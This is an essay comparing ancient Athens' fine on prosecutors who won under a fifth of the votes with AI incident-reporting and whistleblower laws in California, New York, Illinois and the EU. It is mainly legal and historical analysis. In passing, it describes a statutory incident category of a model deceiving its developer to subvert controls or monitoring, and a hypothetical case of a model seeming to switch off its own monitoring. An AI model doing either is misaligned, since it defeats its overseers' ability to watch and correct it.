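# The Athenian fine on failed accusers and whether AI incident and whistleblower reporting should copy it

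## Who reports AI incidents and dangers, and what a false report costs

In classical Athens, a citizen who brought a public prosecution and won less than one-fifth of the jurors' votes owed 1,000 drachmas and lost some or all of his right to prosecute again. This one-fifth rule depended only on the vote count, so an honest accuser with a weak case faced the same penalty as a malicious one with no case. Athens relied on volunteers to bring most public cases, and some of them prosecuted for money or out of spite.

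Authorities that oversee artificial intelligence are beginning to rely on volunteers too. Since January 2026, anyone may report a serious AI incident to the state of California, and New York and Illinois must set up similar channels under laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Employees of AI companies who warn the authorities have new legal protection. But competitors and aggrieved former employees can use the same channels. Would a penalty like the Athenian fine deter bad-faith reports without also silencing people who honestly believe they have seen something dangerous?

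An incident report is a notice to an authority or a database that an AI system has caused harm, or nearly did. A whistleblower disclosure is information about danger or wrongdoing from someone with inside access, such as an employee or contractor.

A good-faith report is one that its author reasonably believes to be true, whether or not it proves correct. Suppose a safety engineer finds logs in which a model seems to have switched off its own monitoring, and reports it. A week later, colleagues trace the gap in the logs to a faulty logging tool. The report was wrong, but it was made in good faith because the engineer had reason to believe it.

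A strategic report is one that somebody files for what the filing itself brings: harm to a rival, leverage, a reward. A start-up that reports a competitor's model on the eve of its launch, hoping that an inquiry will delay it, has filed a strategic report. (The allegation may even be true. What makes it strategic is the motive.)

Noise is the wider category of reports that take up an authority's attention without giving it useful information. The people who send them need not be malicious. A user adds noise by reporting a "critical safety incident" because a chatbot got a train time wrong, and so does a company lawyer who reports every minor malfunction to be on the safe side.

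A chilling effect is the loss of honest reports because people fear a penalty for making them. If the engineer with the odd logs knows that logs are sometimes misleading and that a mistaken report would bring a large fine, the safe course is to say nothing.

### Reports that developers must file

The most formal kind of report comes from the companies themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers": those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every critical safety incident, a term with four branches:

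- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

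"Catastrophic" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack. Only the deception branch covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed.

New York and Illinois adopted this definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some Illinois duties, including published safety frameworks and outside audits, don't start until 2028, but incident reporting starts with the rest of the act in January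 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice gives more detailed guidance for the largest general-purpose models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

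| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having facts enough for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
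| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours from having facts enough for a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

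In all three American states a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The European process runs longer at the other end. While an incident remains unresolved, signatories owe an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it, with an analysis of the root cause. (Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They report to national authorities.)

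A developer gains little by filing a report beyond avoiding a fine for not filing. That fine can reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, face these fines, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, which removes one reason not to file.

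A developer that files a mistaken incident report may amend it. None of the three statutes fines a developer merely because the reported incident turns out not to have happened. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the reporting deadline can start running as soon as the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the law compels some reports before anyone is sure. It would be odd to fine a company for a mistaken suspicion that the law required it to report.

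The three laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a misleading incident report might well fall under that ban. But they exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an error alone isn't a violation. The strictest accuracy rule in these statutes applies to the registration statement, which lists a large developer's owners, addresses and contacts. In New York and Illinois, a developer that puts false information in it risks a penalty of $1,000 for each day it leaves the error uncorrected, and the text doesn't mention intent.

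### Reports from the public

The California Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public and developers can file reports confidentially. SB 53 requires four items on the form: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the filer's name, supporting evidence or an oath. New York and Illinois require the same four items.

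Members of the public have no duty to report, and so no deadline. In all three states, officials "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. That discretion is the main protection against noise in the public channel, because an overwhelmed office can lawfully leave complaints about rude chatbots unread, but it also allows officials to leave a true warning unread.

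The state gives honest filers nothing for reporting. A strategic filer might gain something, though less than one would expect. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a company that wants bad headlines for its rival would have to leak the story itself. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The strategic filer's remaining advantage is the chance of starting an official inquiry, since the authorities may pass reports on to other parts of government.

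None of the three states penalises a member of the public whose report turns out to be unfounded. General laws on lying to officials still apply, but the main federal one applies only if the speaker knew the statement was false.

Someone outside the company will rarely know whether a thief has copied a model's weights or whether a model has deceived its developer. People will report what they can see, such as a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or a system that gave out instructions for a weapon. Many of those reports will describe something real and worrying that falls outside the four branches of the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. A fine for failing to meet that definition would penalize people for reporting real problems.

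The number of such reports California has received is not yet public. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish each year anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### Disclosures from insiders

Employees of AI companies can often see dangers that the public can't, but they risk far more by reporting them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the dangers that worried them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show a gap in the law.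 Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of the law, and the dangers that worried the signers weren't yet illegal.

SB 53 partly fills the gap. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for passing on information if the employee has reasonable cause to think it shows either a breach of the act or a catastrophic risk that puts the public in real and identifiable danger. The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The act sets no deadline for reporting. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

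An employee who alleges retaliation has to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The California law also requires a judge who is deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal to consider its chilling effect on other covered employees.

The weak point of SB 53's new whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. A product engineer who notices a danger is not covered, although Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law protects any employee who reports an actual violation, including a violation of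 SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's narrow category, but it leaves in place the protection of the state's older Whistleblower Act, which covers any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so insiders there must rely on the state's general labour law.

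The EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU rules, to AI cases. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the date from which employees with contracts under EU law can enforce that protection. The AI Office runs an online tool for receiving disclosures. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

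The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any AI company who reasonably believe what they report. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a superior with power to act.

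Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find two serious gaps in it. First, an insider who reports a danger that breaks no law would also have to show that the employer had failed "to appropriately respond". That phrase has no settled meaning, and any cosmetic response would give the employer a defence. Second, the bill doesn't protect researchers at independent evaluation organisations against a developer whose models they test, because the developer doesn't employ them. These researchers test models before release and may be the first to notice that a developer has misreported its results. Gaps like these can lead to complaints being dismissed. Under an earlier law for employees of listed companies, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the complainant worked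 for a subsidiary.

### No fine for being wrong, and no reward for being right

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not penalize employees or members of the public merely because their reports prove unfounded. Gitau and colleagues mention no such penalty in the federal bill. They want to add penalties for retaliation, of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide revenue for a company. The Whistleblower Directive provides for penalties against reporters only if they knowingly report falsehoods.

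An insider can still be punished for a careless or malicious report, but by the employer, who is also the subject of the complaint. Protection against retaliation depends on reasonable belief (or, under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, on good faith), and someone who reports without it loses that protection. The employer may then be free to dismiss them.

The American statutes don't pay for information either. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case. The federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay, but only for people whose employer retaliated against them. Under securities law, by contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

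Even where there is no bounty, employment law may give someone a strategic reason to report. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work can make a disclosure first, and the company must then prove that the disclosure played no part in the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a disclosure, which would strengthen the employee's position. This presumption would help honest employees, who seldom have proof of why they lost their jobs, but it would help dishonest ones just as much if their reports met the reasonable-belief test.

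## How the Athenian penalty worked

Unlike the American AI laws, Athenian law fined people whose accusations failed badly. This was risky because the city depended on volunteers to bring accusations.

### Why Athens relied on volunteers

Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC had no police to investigate crimes and no public prosecutor's office. Brewminate's *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* describes everyone in the courts, from magistrates to jurors, as essentially a layman, which suited a democracy run by ordinary citizens. If an official stole public money, he went to court only if a citizen chose to prosecute him.

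Athens relied on volunteers to prosecute wrongdoers and appointed its own prosecutors only in a few serious cases, according to Sato's *Out-of-Court Settlement and Public Opinion in Democratic Athens* (2015). Sato quotes the politician Lycurgus, who told a jury in 331 BC that neither the laws nor the jurors' votes had any force unless a prosecutor brought wrongdoers before them. Other Greek cities used volunteers too. Rubinstein's *Volunteer Prosecutors in the Greek World* draws on more than eighty mentions of them in inscriptions from outside Athens.

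Only the injured party could bring a private suit, but any willing citizen could usually bring a public suit on the city's behalf, even if the offence had done him no harm. The most common form of public suit was the graphe, a written indictment. Several other forms covered particular situations. One was the phasis, a denunciation used against targets including merchants and their ships.

The Athenians called a man who abused this openness, for money or out of spite, a sycophant.

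### From the summons to the vote

The early steps of a public suit are easiest to see in a case that never reached a jury. We know of it from *Against Theocrines* (translated in 1939), a speech that survives among those of Demosthenes. The speaker, a young man called Epichares, is far from neutral, because Theocrines had brought about his father's conviction and a fine of ten talents, or 60,000 drachmas.

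According to Epichares, Theocrines wanted to denounce a merchant ship belonging to a man named Micon. He summoned Micon to appear and gave a written charge to the secretary of the port overseers, the magistrates responsible. For a long time the charge hung outside their meeting-place, where anyone could read it. Eventually the magistrates called Theocrines to the anakrisis, the preliminary hearing, but he did not come.

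When a prosecutor did come, the magistrate could question both parties and refuse a charge that did not match the law behind it. *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* (Harris 1999) gives the example of Dionysodorus, who accused Agoratus of murder before a board of magistrates known as the Eleven. They would not accept the case until he reworded the charge so that it fell within their powers. The magistrates checked the form of the charge but left the jurors to judge the evidence, so a weak case in proper form could still go to trial.

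A public trial lasted a whole day and required many jurors. Lanni (2026), in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, explains that the city chose a pool of 6,000 jurors by lot each year, probably from volunteers aged 30 or over. In the fourth century, those who turned up on a given morning went through a second lottery, which assigned them to courts. A public suit usually had 501 jurors, and an important political case could have as many as 2,501.

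The two sides spoke for equal times, measured by water clocks. The jurors then voted in secret without discussing the case. According to the encyclopedia article *Law court (ancient Athens)*, each juror dropped the ballot he wanted to count into a bronze urn and discarded the other in a wooden one. A simple majority decided the verdict, but the size of the minority mattered too:

| Votes for the prosecutor, out of 501 | Result |
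|---|---|
| 251 or more | Conviction |
| 101 to 250 | Acquittal, and no penalty for the prosecutor |
| 100 or fewer | Acquittal, and the prosecutor owes 1,000 drachmas and loses some or all of his right to prosecute |

(A fifth of 501 is 100.2, so the prosecutor needed 101 votes to be safe.)

A prosecutor could lose without being fined even if almost four in five jurors voted against him. Lycurgus lost by a single vote in the case where he praised prosecutors, so the one-fifth rule did not apply to him.

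Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, argues from the wording of several ancient texts that the penalty followed automatically when the accuser's vote count fell below the threshold. Harris points out that the acquitted man did not have to prove that his accuser had lied or lacked reasonable cause, and that the jurors did not vote again on whether the accuser deserved the penalty.

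### The evidence for the rule

No copy of the law survives that all historians trust. The fullest description comes from *On Laws*, a lost work by Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor as head of his school. Later scholars quoted it in a dictionary of legal terms and in a marginal note on a speech by Demosthenes. For public cases, Theophrastus gives the one-fifth threshold and the fine. He adds that the prosecutor suffered a form of atimia, or loss of civic rights, and could no longer bring certain kinds of prosecution.

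Speeches from actual trials support him. In the case against Theocrines, the clerk read the law aloud and Epichares then paraphrased it for the jurors, giving the same threshold and fine. A litigant could twist a law in his own favour, but he could hardly misstate a figure the jurors had just heard.

Epichares doesn't mention the loss of rights. Apollodorus, who was suing a man named Nicostratus, does. He told the jury that he was risking both the fine and his right ever to bring a public suit again. (He left out the condition about a fifth of the votes, which made him sound braver than he was.)

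Another speech in the Demosthenic collection, the second *Against Aristogeiton*, also states that the loser gives up the right to bring several kinds of prosecution, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Harris relied on it in 1999 as the work of Demosthenes, but by 2019 he regarded it as a forgery, probably from the Hellenistic period, by someone who knew some Athenian law.

### What 1,000 drachmas meant

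By Lanni's figures, a workman earned about one drachma a day at the end of the fifth century and between 1.5 and 2.5 drachmas in the second half of the fourth. The fine stayed at 1,000 drachmas, so it fell from about 1,000 days' wages to between 400 and 670, which was still ruinous for a man who lived by his labour.

The fine was also large compared with the jury's pay. Each juror received three obols, or half a drachma, so a jury of 501 cost the city about 250 drachmas for the day. A failed prosecutor owed the city about four times that amount.

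Sato notes that a wealthy citizen might not have found the fine too expensive. Someone else could also put up the money. Andocides claimed that his enemy Callias paid Cephisius 1,000 drachmas to prosecute him, the same amount Cephisius would have owed if he had lost badly. For a politician who regularly fought his rivals in court, the ban on prosecuting was probably a more serious threat than the fine.

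### Socrates and the votes for Meletus

The most famous reference to the rule is a joke Socrates makes in Plato's *Apology* (in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, translated in 1914). In 399 BC a jury convicted Socrates of impiety. Meletus had brought the charge, and Anytus and Lycon had spoken in support. Socrates tells the jurors that he is surprised the vote was so close, and that he would have gone free if only thirty votes had gone the other way. He adds that Meletus, without the help of Anytus and Lycon, would have owed 1,000 drachmas for failing to get a fifth of the votes.

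Plato doesn't give the size of the jury, but 501 is the usual assumption. If a switch of thirty votes would have been just enough to acquit Socrates, then 280 jurors voted to convict and 221 to acquit, because the switch would have made it 251 to 250 in his favour. Socrates then pretends that the three accusers each won an equal share of the 280 votes. That gives Meletus about 93, which is below the 101 he needed.

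Socrates' joke works even if "thirty" is a round number. If fifty votes had needed to change sides, 300 jurors would have voted against him, or 100 for each of the three accusers, which is still just short of a fifth of the votes.

The law counted all the votes for conviction together rather than dividing them in this way, so with 280 of them Meletus had won his case and owed nothing. Plato doesn't explain the rule, so he must have expected his readers to know the fine and the fraction already. He also has Socrates say that Meletus alone would have had to pay, which suggests that only the official prosecutor, and not his supporters, risked the fine.

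### Did a failed prosecutor lose the right to bring every public suit?

Historians agree about the fine but have disagreed about the ban. Mogens Herman Hansen, a leading historian of Athenian democracy, argued in the 1970s that a failed prosecutor lost only the right to bring the same type of case again. On this view, a man who had lost an impiety case badly could still prosecute someone for proposing an illegal decree. Harris thinks a failed prosecutor permanently lost the right to bring any public suit.

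The main evidence for Hansen's view is that some people seem to have kept prosecuting after failing. Euboulides, for example, appeared in court as an accuser even though, according to his opponent Euxitheus, he had earlier won less than a fifth of the votes in an impiety case. Harris replies that Euxitheus offers no proof of the earlier defeat. A better reply is that the ban on volunteering to prosecute may not have applied, because the later case was not an ordinary public suit. Euxitheus's home district had struck him off its list of citizens, he had appealed, and the district had chosen Euboulides to help argue its side.

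Androtion's example is harder to explain away. His enemy Diodorus told a jury that Androtion had lost an impiety case by the same wide margin and had paid the fine. Diodorus also said that Androtion had brought a case against an illegal decree, which was certainly a public suit. Douglas MacDowell, another authority on Athenian law, took this as support for Hansen. Harris suspects that Diodorus exaggerated the defeat, and that he mentioned only the fine because mentioning a ban would have exposed the contradiction in his story.

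Speakers did have reason to exaggerate, and Lanni cites recent work warning that the vote counts they report may be unreliable. But Harris's explanation assumes what he needs to prove, that the ban covered every public suit. If it covered only impiety cases, Diodorus's story contains no contradiction, and he may have been telling the truth.

The argument therefore depends on the descriptions of the rule, and the meaning of one of them depends on a single Greek letter. In the marginal note, Theophrastus's list of forbidden actions begins with indicting anything *paranomon*, "illegal", with a short final *o*. Many editors have changed this to a long *o*, which produces the technical name of one suit, the indictment for an illegal decree. That change turns a general ban into a much narrower one.

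Harris keeps the short *o* because it appears in the only manuscript that contains the note. He admits that the dictionary's version of the passage suggests a narrower meaning, but he considers that version unreliable, partly because it disagrees with another ancient author about impeachments.

Apollodorus's speech seems to me to be stronger evidence than the disputed letter.

Apollodorus was using a procedure for listing property that the city could confiscate, not an ordinary indictment, yet he told the jury that he might never be able to indict anyone again. If Hansen were right, he would have risked only the right to bring more property cases of that kind. He may have been exaggerating, as he did about the threshold, but that would be an odd exaggeration if everybody knew the ban was narrow.

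Wallace, in *Withdrawing Graphai in Ancient Athens*, disputes much of what Harris has written about the rule but accepts his view on this point. The wide ban is the better supported of the two, although Androtion's later prosecution is hard to reconcile with it.

### Could an accuser drop the case?

The law that the clerk read out against Theocrines also fined a prosecutor who started a public suit and did not "follow through". Yet Athenians dropped public suits quite often, and some freely admitted it.

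Phrastor, for example, discovered that his wife was not a citizen's daughter, as he had believed, and sent her away without returning her dowry. When her guardian Stephanus sued him, Phrastor brought a public indictment against Stephanus for passing off a foreigner's daughter as a citizen. They then agreed to drop their cases. Phrastor later testified to all this before a jury, which he would hardly have done if dropping the indictment in this way had been an offence.

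Harris thinks the offence was lodging a charge and then failing to turn up. A prosecutor could formally withdraw the charge at the anakrisis, or he could take the case to trial. Harris relies on two men who suffered, or faced, a penalty. Theocrines did not answer when the magistrates called him to the hearing. Neither did Euctemon, who had accused Demosthenes of deserting from the army, and Demosthenes reports that Euctemon lost his rights because he had not pursued the charge.

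Wallace thinks the offence was taking money. Epichares repeatedly complains that Theocrines had sold his cases, and he describes the law as a measure against sycophants. On Harris's theory, Theocrines could have escaped all trouble by going to the hearing and withdrawing the charge there, and Wallace reasonably asks why he didn't.

But Wallace's theory also has a problem. Epichares also accuses Theocrines of taking money to drop several indictments for illegal decrees. He calls the practice harmful to the democracy, but Harris points out that Epichares never says those settlements were illegal. If payment made a withdrawal criminal, we would expect him to say so.

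In *A Response to Robert Wallace*, Harris argues that the law covered three separate offences: winning less than a fifth of the votes, not following through with a case, and settling in a way that broke other laws, such as those that protected the treasury's share of a fine. He thinks Epichares accused Theocrines of the last two, which would explain why Epichares dwells on both the missed hearing and the bribe. Sato more cautiously writes that the evidence proves that prosecutors who missed the hearing faced a penalty, but not that they had a right to withdraw there.

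The three historians also disagree about the penalty for abandoning a case. Harris believes it was a fine and a ban, the same as for a bad defeat. The dictionary's version of Theophrastus says so, and Euctemon's fate is consistent with it. But Harris later called that version unreliable when he was arguing about the scope of the ban, which weakens it as evidence for his view here. Wallace believes there was only a fine, except for charges of desertion. His best argument is that Epichares never mentions a ban, even though Epichares's whole case was that Theocrines had no right to prosecute. Harris answers that Epichares doesn't mention the ban for a bad defeat either, which nobody doubts. But Theocrines's case against Micon had never come to a vote, so Epichares had no reason to mention that ban. Sato suggests a compromise, in which the ban was an extra penalty that did not follow automatically.

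A prosecutor could also abandon a case without withdrawing it. Either side could ask for a postponement by swearing an oath, known as a *hypomosia*, and the case lapsed if the prosecutor never revived it. Some prosecutors waited years before going ahead. Aeschines charged Ctesiphon in 336 BC with proposing an illegal honour for Demosthenes, but did not bring him to trial until 330.

On any of these accounts, an accuser could often drop a case before trial without paying anything. The one-fifth penalty was aimed at people who insisted on putting a very weak case before a jury. Harris sees a practical reason for this leniency, since each settled case saved the city a day's pay for 501 jurors. The drawback was that blackmailers could threaten to prosecute and then withdraw the threat at little expense.

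### Fees and penalties in private suits

In private suits, Athens discouraged weak claims with court fees. Both sides paid before the trial, and the loser then reimbursed the winner. According to Harris, each side paid 3 drachmas for a claim between 100 and 1,000 drachmas, 30 drachmas for a larger one, and nothing for a claim below 100. Most public prosecutors paid no fee.

One exception to this suggests that someone who stood to gain from a case was expected to contribute to its cost. A man who prosecuted a neighbour for cutting down too many olive trees shared the fine with the city, and Wallace, in *Response to Douglas M. MacDowell*, notes that he had to pay court fees on the share he would receive.

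Some private suits also carried the *epobelia*, a penalty of one obol for every drachma claimed, or one-sixth of the total. In the earliest known example, from about 403 BC, Callimachus claimed 10,000 drachmas, but a witness testified that an arbitrator had already settled the dispute. Callimachus could have sued the witness for lying, but decided against it because he would have owed about 1,667 drachmas if he won less than a fifth of the votes. Instead he persuaded an official to accept the original claim again, in a form that put only the court fees at risk.

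It isn't clear how widely the one-sixth penalty applied. Wallace thinks there was no general rule and that individual laws imposed it on particular kinds of case, including some commercial disputes. He suspects that Demosthenes, then a young orphan suing his guardians, was exaggerating when he told the jury he would owe one-sixth if he lost. Historians also disagree about whether a litigant always had to lose badly to owe the penalty. MacDowell concluded that in the counter-indictment procedure the loser paid even if he lost by a single vote, but Wallace finds this too harsh to believe.

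The penalty in private suits grew with the size of the claim, reaching 1,000 drachmas only when the claim was for 6,000, and it compensated the defendant for his trouble. The fine in public suits was the same whether the prosecutor sought a small fine or the death penalty, and all of it went to the city rather than to the man he had wrongly accused.

### Accusers who ran no risk

The one-fifth rule did not apply to every public accusation. Harris finds no sign that it covered prosecutors whom the city or a local district had appointed, and he thinks it would have been unfair to punish them for losing a case they had not chosen to bring.

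Other exceptions depended on whom the accuser was trying to protect. A citizen could denounce the mistreatment of an orphan or an heiress to the archon, the magistrate who looked after their interests. In a speech by Isaeus, *On the Estate of Pyrrhus* (translated in 1927), the speaker reminds the jury that such an accuser paid no court fees, and no fine even if he won no votes. The defendant, however, faced extreme penalties if he lost. Sato adds that charges of mistreating parents carried a similar exemption. These victims would have found it hard to go to court themselves, so they needed someone else to bring the case.

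Athens made the rules stricter, however, for people who accused merchants and shipowners. Epichares told the jury that anyone who brought a baseless charge against them was liable to arrest and other punishments as well as the 1,000-drachma fine. Athens depended on imported grain and could not risk letting blackmailers drive traders away.

The most important exception was for impeachments, which dealt with grave public crimes such as treason and plots to overthrow the democracy. The orator Hyperides remarked that an accuser who brought one ran no risk. Later sources give conflicting accounts of the penalty. One reports that a failed accuser owed the usual 1,000 drachmas but kept his right to prosecute, while in the dictionary's version of Theophrastus the jurors decided the penalty. Hansen explained the conflict by arguing that there was no penalty at first and that the Athenians introduced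 the fine between 333 and 330 BC, but Rubinstein doubts that they ever introduced it.

Harris suggests that the Athenians exempted impeachments because they did not want to discourage citizens from prosecuting serious crimes. If he is right, they understood that the ordinary penalty could deter accusers the city needed, and they preferred to tolerate some bad accusations when the danger was great enough.

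## Whether the penalty restrained Athenian accusers

Athenians complained about malicious prosecutors for at least a century. Aristophanes mocked them on stage in 425 BC, and in 324 BC a speaker urged a jury to cut one out of the city as a surgeon cuts out a cancer. The one-fifth rule was in force for at least the last 75 of those years, so it did not end the complaints. It may still have reduced the abuse, but this is hard to judge because almost everyone who described the abuse had a reason to exaggerate it.

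### What made someone a sycophant

The word "sycophant" seems to mean "fig-revealer", and nobody knows why. The historian Matthew Christ, in *Sycophancy and Attitudes to Litigation*, says sycophants were usually accused of bringing false charges, blackmailing people by threatening to sue them, and using the courts for their own ends. Kucharski (2012), in *Vindictive Prosecution in Classical Athens*, cites a longer list that includes slander, quibbling, raking up old offences and going to court too often. Sycophants supposedly made money from blackmail, from clients who wanted an enemy prosecuted, and from the rewards that a few procedures gave to successful prosecutors.

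Sycophants appear in several of Aristophanes' comedies. The one in *Plutus* (388 BC) insists that he is a patriot. He has no farm and no trade, and when someone asks how he lives, he answers that he volunteers. He says that the laws need somebody to enforce them and that the city leaves the job to anyone who is willing. His questioner replies that the city has a poor protector. The objection to him is that he meddles in other people's business, and, as Kucharski points out, nobody in the scene asks whether his accusations are true.

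An accurate accuser could therefore be called a sycophant too. One man who prosecuted a group of grain dealers told the court that his acquaintances had warned him the jurors would take him for a sycophant even if they were sure the dealers were guilty.

The speeches are no more reliable than the comedies, because the speakers were trying to win. The most colourful attack on a sycophant is the first speech *Against Aristogeiton*. The speaker says that Aristogeiton, while in prison, stole a document from another prisoner, fought with him, bit off the man's nose and swallowed it. The speaker treats this as proof that Aristogeiton is a sycophant, but it doesn't show whether his prosecutions were dishonest.

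Court verdicts would be better evidence, but Christ knows of no actual prosecution under the Athenian rules against sycophancy. These rules provided a public suit specifically for sycophancy and let the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, hear complaints once a year against up to three citizens and three resident foreigners. The charge was hard to prove because blackmailers worked in private, and anyone who brought it risked looking like a sycophant himself.

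### Was the abuse real?

In 1990 two historians took opposite sides of this question in the same book. Robin Osborne argued that scholars had misread an insult as the name of a profession. He thought volunteer prosecutors were good for the democracy because the threat of a lawsuit made rich and powerful citizens behave. He also doubted that prosecuting paid much, since few procedures offered rewards and few ancient passages mention blackmail.

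David Harvey replied that the abuse was real and listed 34 examples of blackmail. Harris relies on this list when he calls blackmail a common problem. Stephen Todd, another specialist in Athenian law, dismissed the same examples as a few exceptions.

Christ's own view is closer to Osborne's. He sees the sycophant mainly as a bogeyman whom the Athenians used to argue about how a good citizen should behave. Any defendant could call his accuser a sycophant, so volunteer accusers had to explain to the jury why they had come to court. If this is right, fear of the label may explain some of the restraint we might otherwise credit to the fine.

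Harvey's 34 examples are mostly allegations, and some are probably false. But a speaker who made up a story about blackmail needed one the jurors would believe, so the list is good evidence that Athenians thought this kind of blackmail happened, though not of how often it did. Osborne may also be right about the benefits, because the same volunteers could both keep powerful men in check and extort money from them.

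Revenge was another motive, and prosecutors were open about it. Kucharski counts 31 surviving speeches by prosecutors in public cases. The speaker admits to a personal quarrel with the defendant in 11 of them and denies one in only five. The admission could help him, because a man with a grudge was less likely to be prosecuting for money.

Kucharski argues that the penalty targeted baseless suits and would not have stopped someone who found a good case against his enemy. Epichares, whose prosecution of Theocrines provides much of the evidence for the rule, told the jury he had searched Theocrines's conduct for something to charge him with. The one-fifth rule gave people like Epichares a reason to do that research before going to court, but no reason to drop the feud.

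### Fifteen withdrawals and four punishments

The only figures on enforcement come from Hansen, who counted at least fifteen cases in which a prosecutor withdrew a public action and suffered no penalty. He found only four in which the prosecutor was fined and lost some of his rights. He concluded that the Athenians often let such withdrawals go unpunished.

Harris went through Hansen's cases and argued that they do not show this. In some of them, he found, nobody had withdrawn a charge at all:

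- In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates' friend Crito regrets that the case came to court when it could have been avoided. He doesn't explain how, and Meletus never withdrew his charge.
- An official whom a man named Polyzelus had assaulted accepted a private settlement. Nothing suggests that he had ever lodged a formal charge.
- Timarchus allegedly took 2,000 drachmas to betray a case about a man's citizenship. But his home district had appointed him to argue it, and he probably betrayed it by arguing badly.

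In other cases the prosecutor did withdraw, but Harris thinks he did so lawfully, at the preliminary hearing. Demosthenes, for example, impeached Callimedon for plotting with exiles to overthrow the democracy, then dropped the charge. A hostile speaker later cited this as proof that Demosthenes was always changing his mind. The speaker would surely have added that the withdrawal was illegal if it had been.

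Wallace also thinks most withdrawals were legal, although he distinguishes legal from illegal ones differently. On either view, most of Hansen's fifteen prosecutors went unpunished because they had broken no law.

Hansen's comparison also has little to do with the one-fifth rule, because it concerns cases that never came to a vote. After a trial, the officials had already counted the ballots and had little room for leniency. Punishing a man who had abandoned a case was harder, because the city relied on volunteers with grudges to take him to court. Wallace notes that Theocrines had paid nothing for dropping his charge against the merchant Micon by the time Epichares, who wanted to avenge his father, prosecuted him.

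### The prosecutors who disappeared

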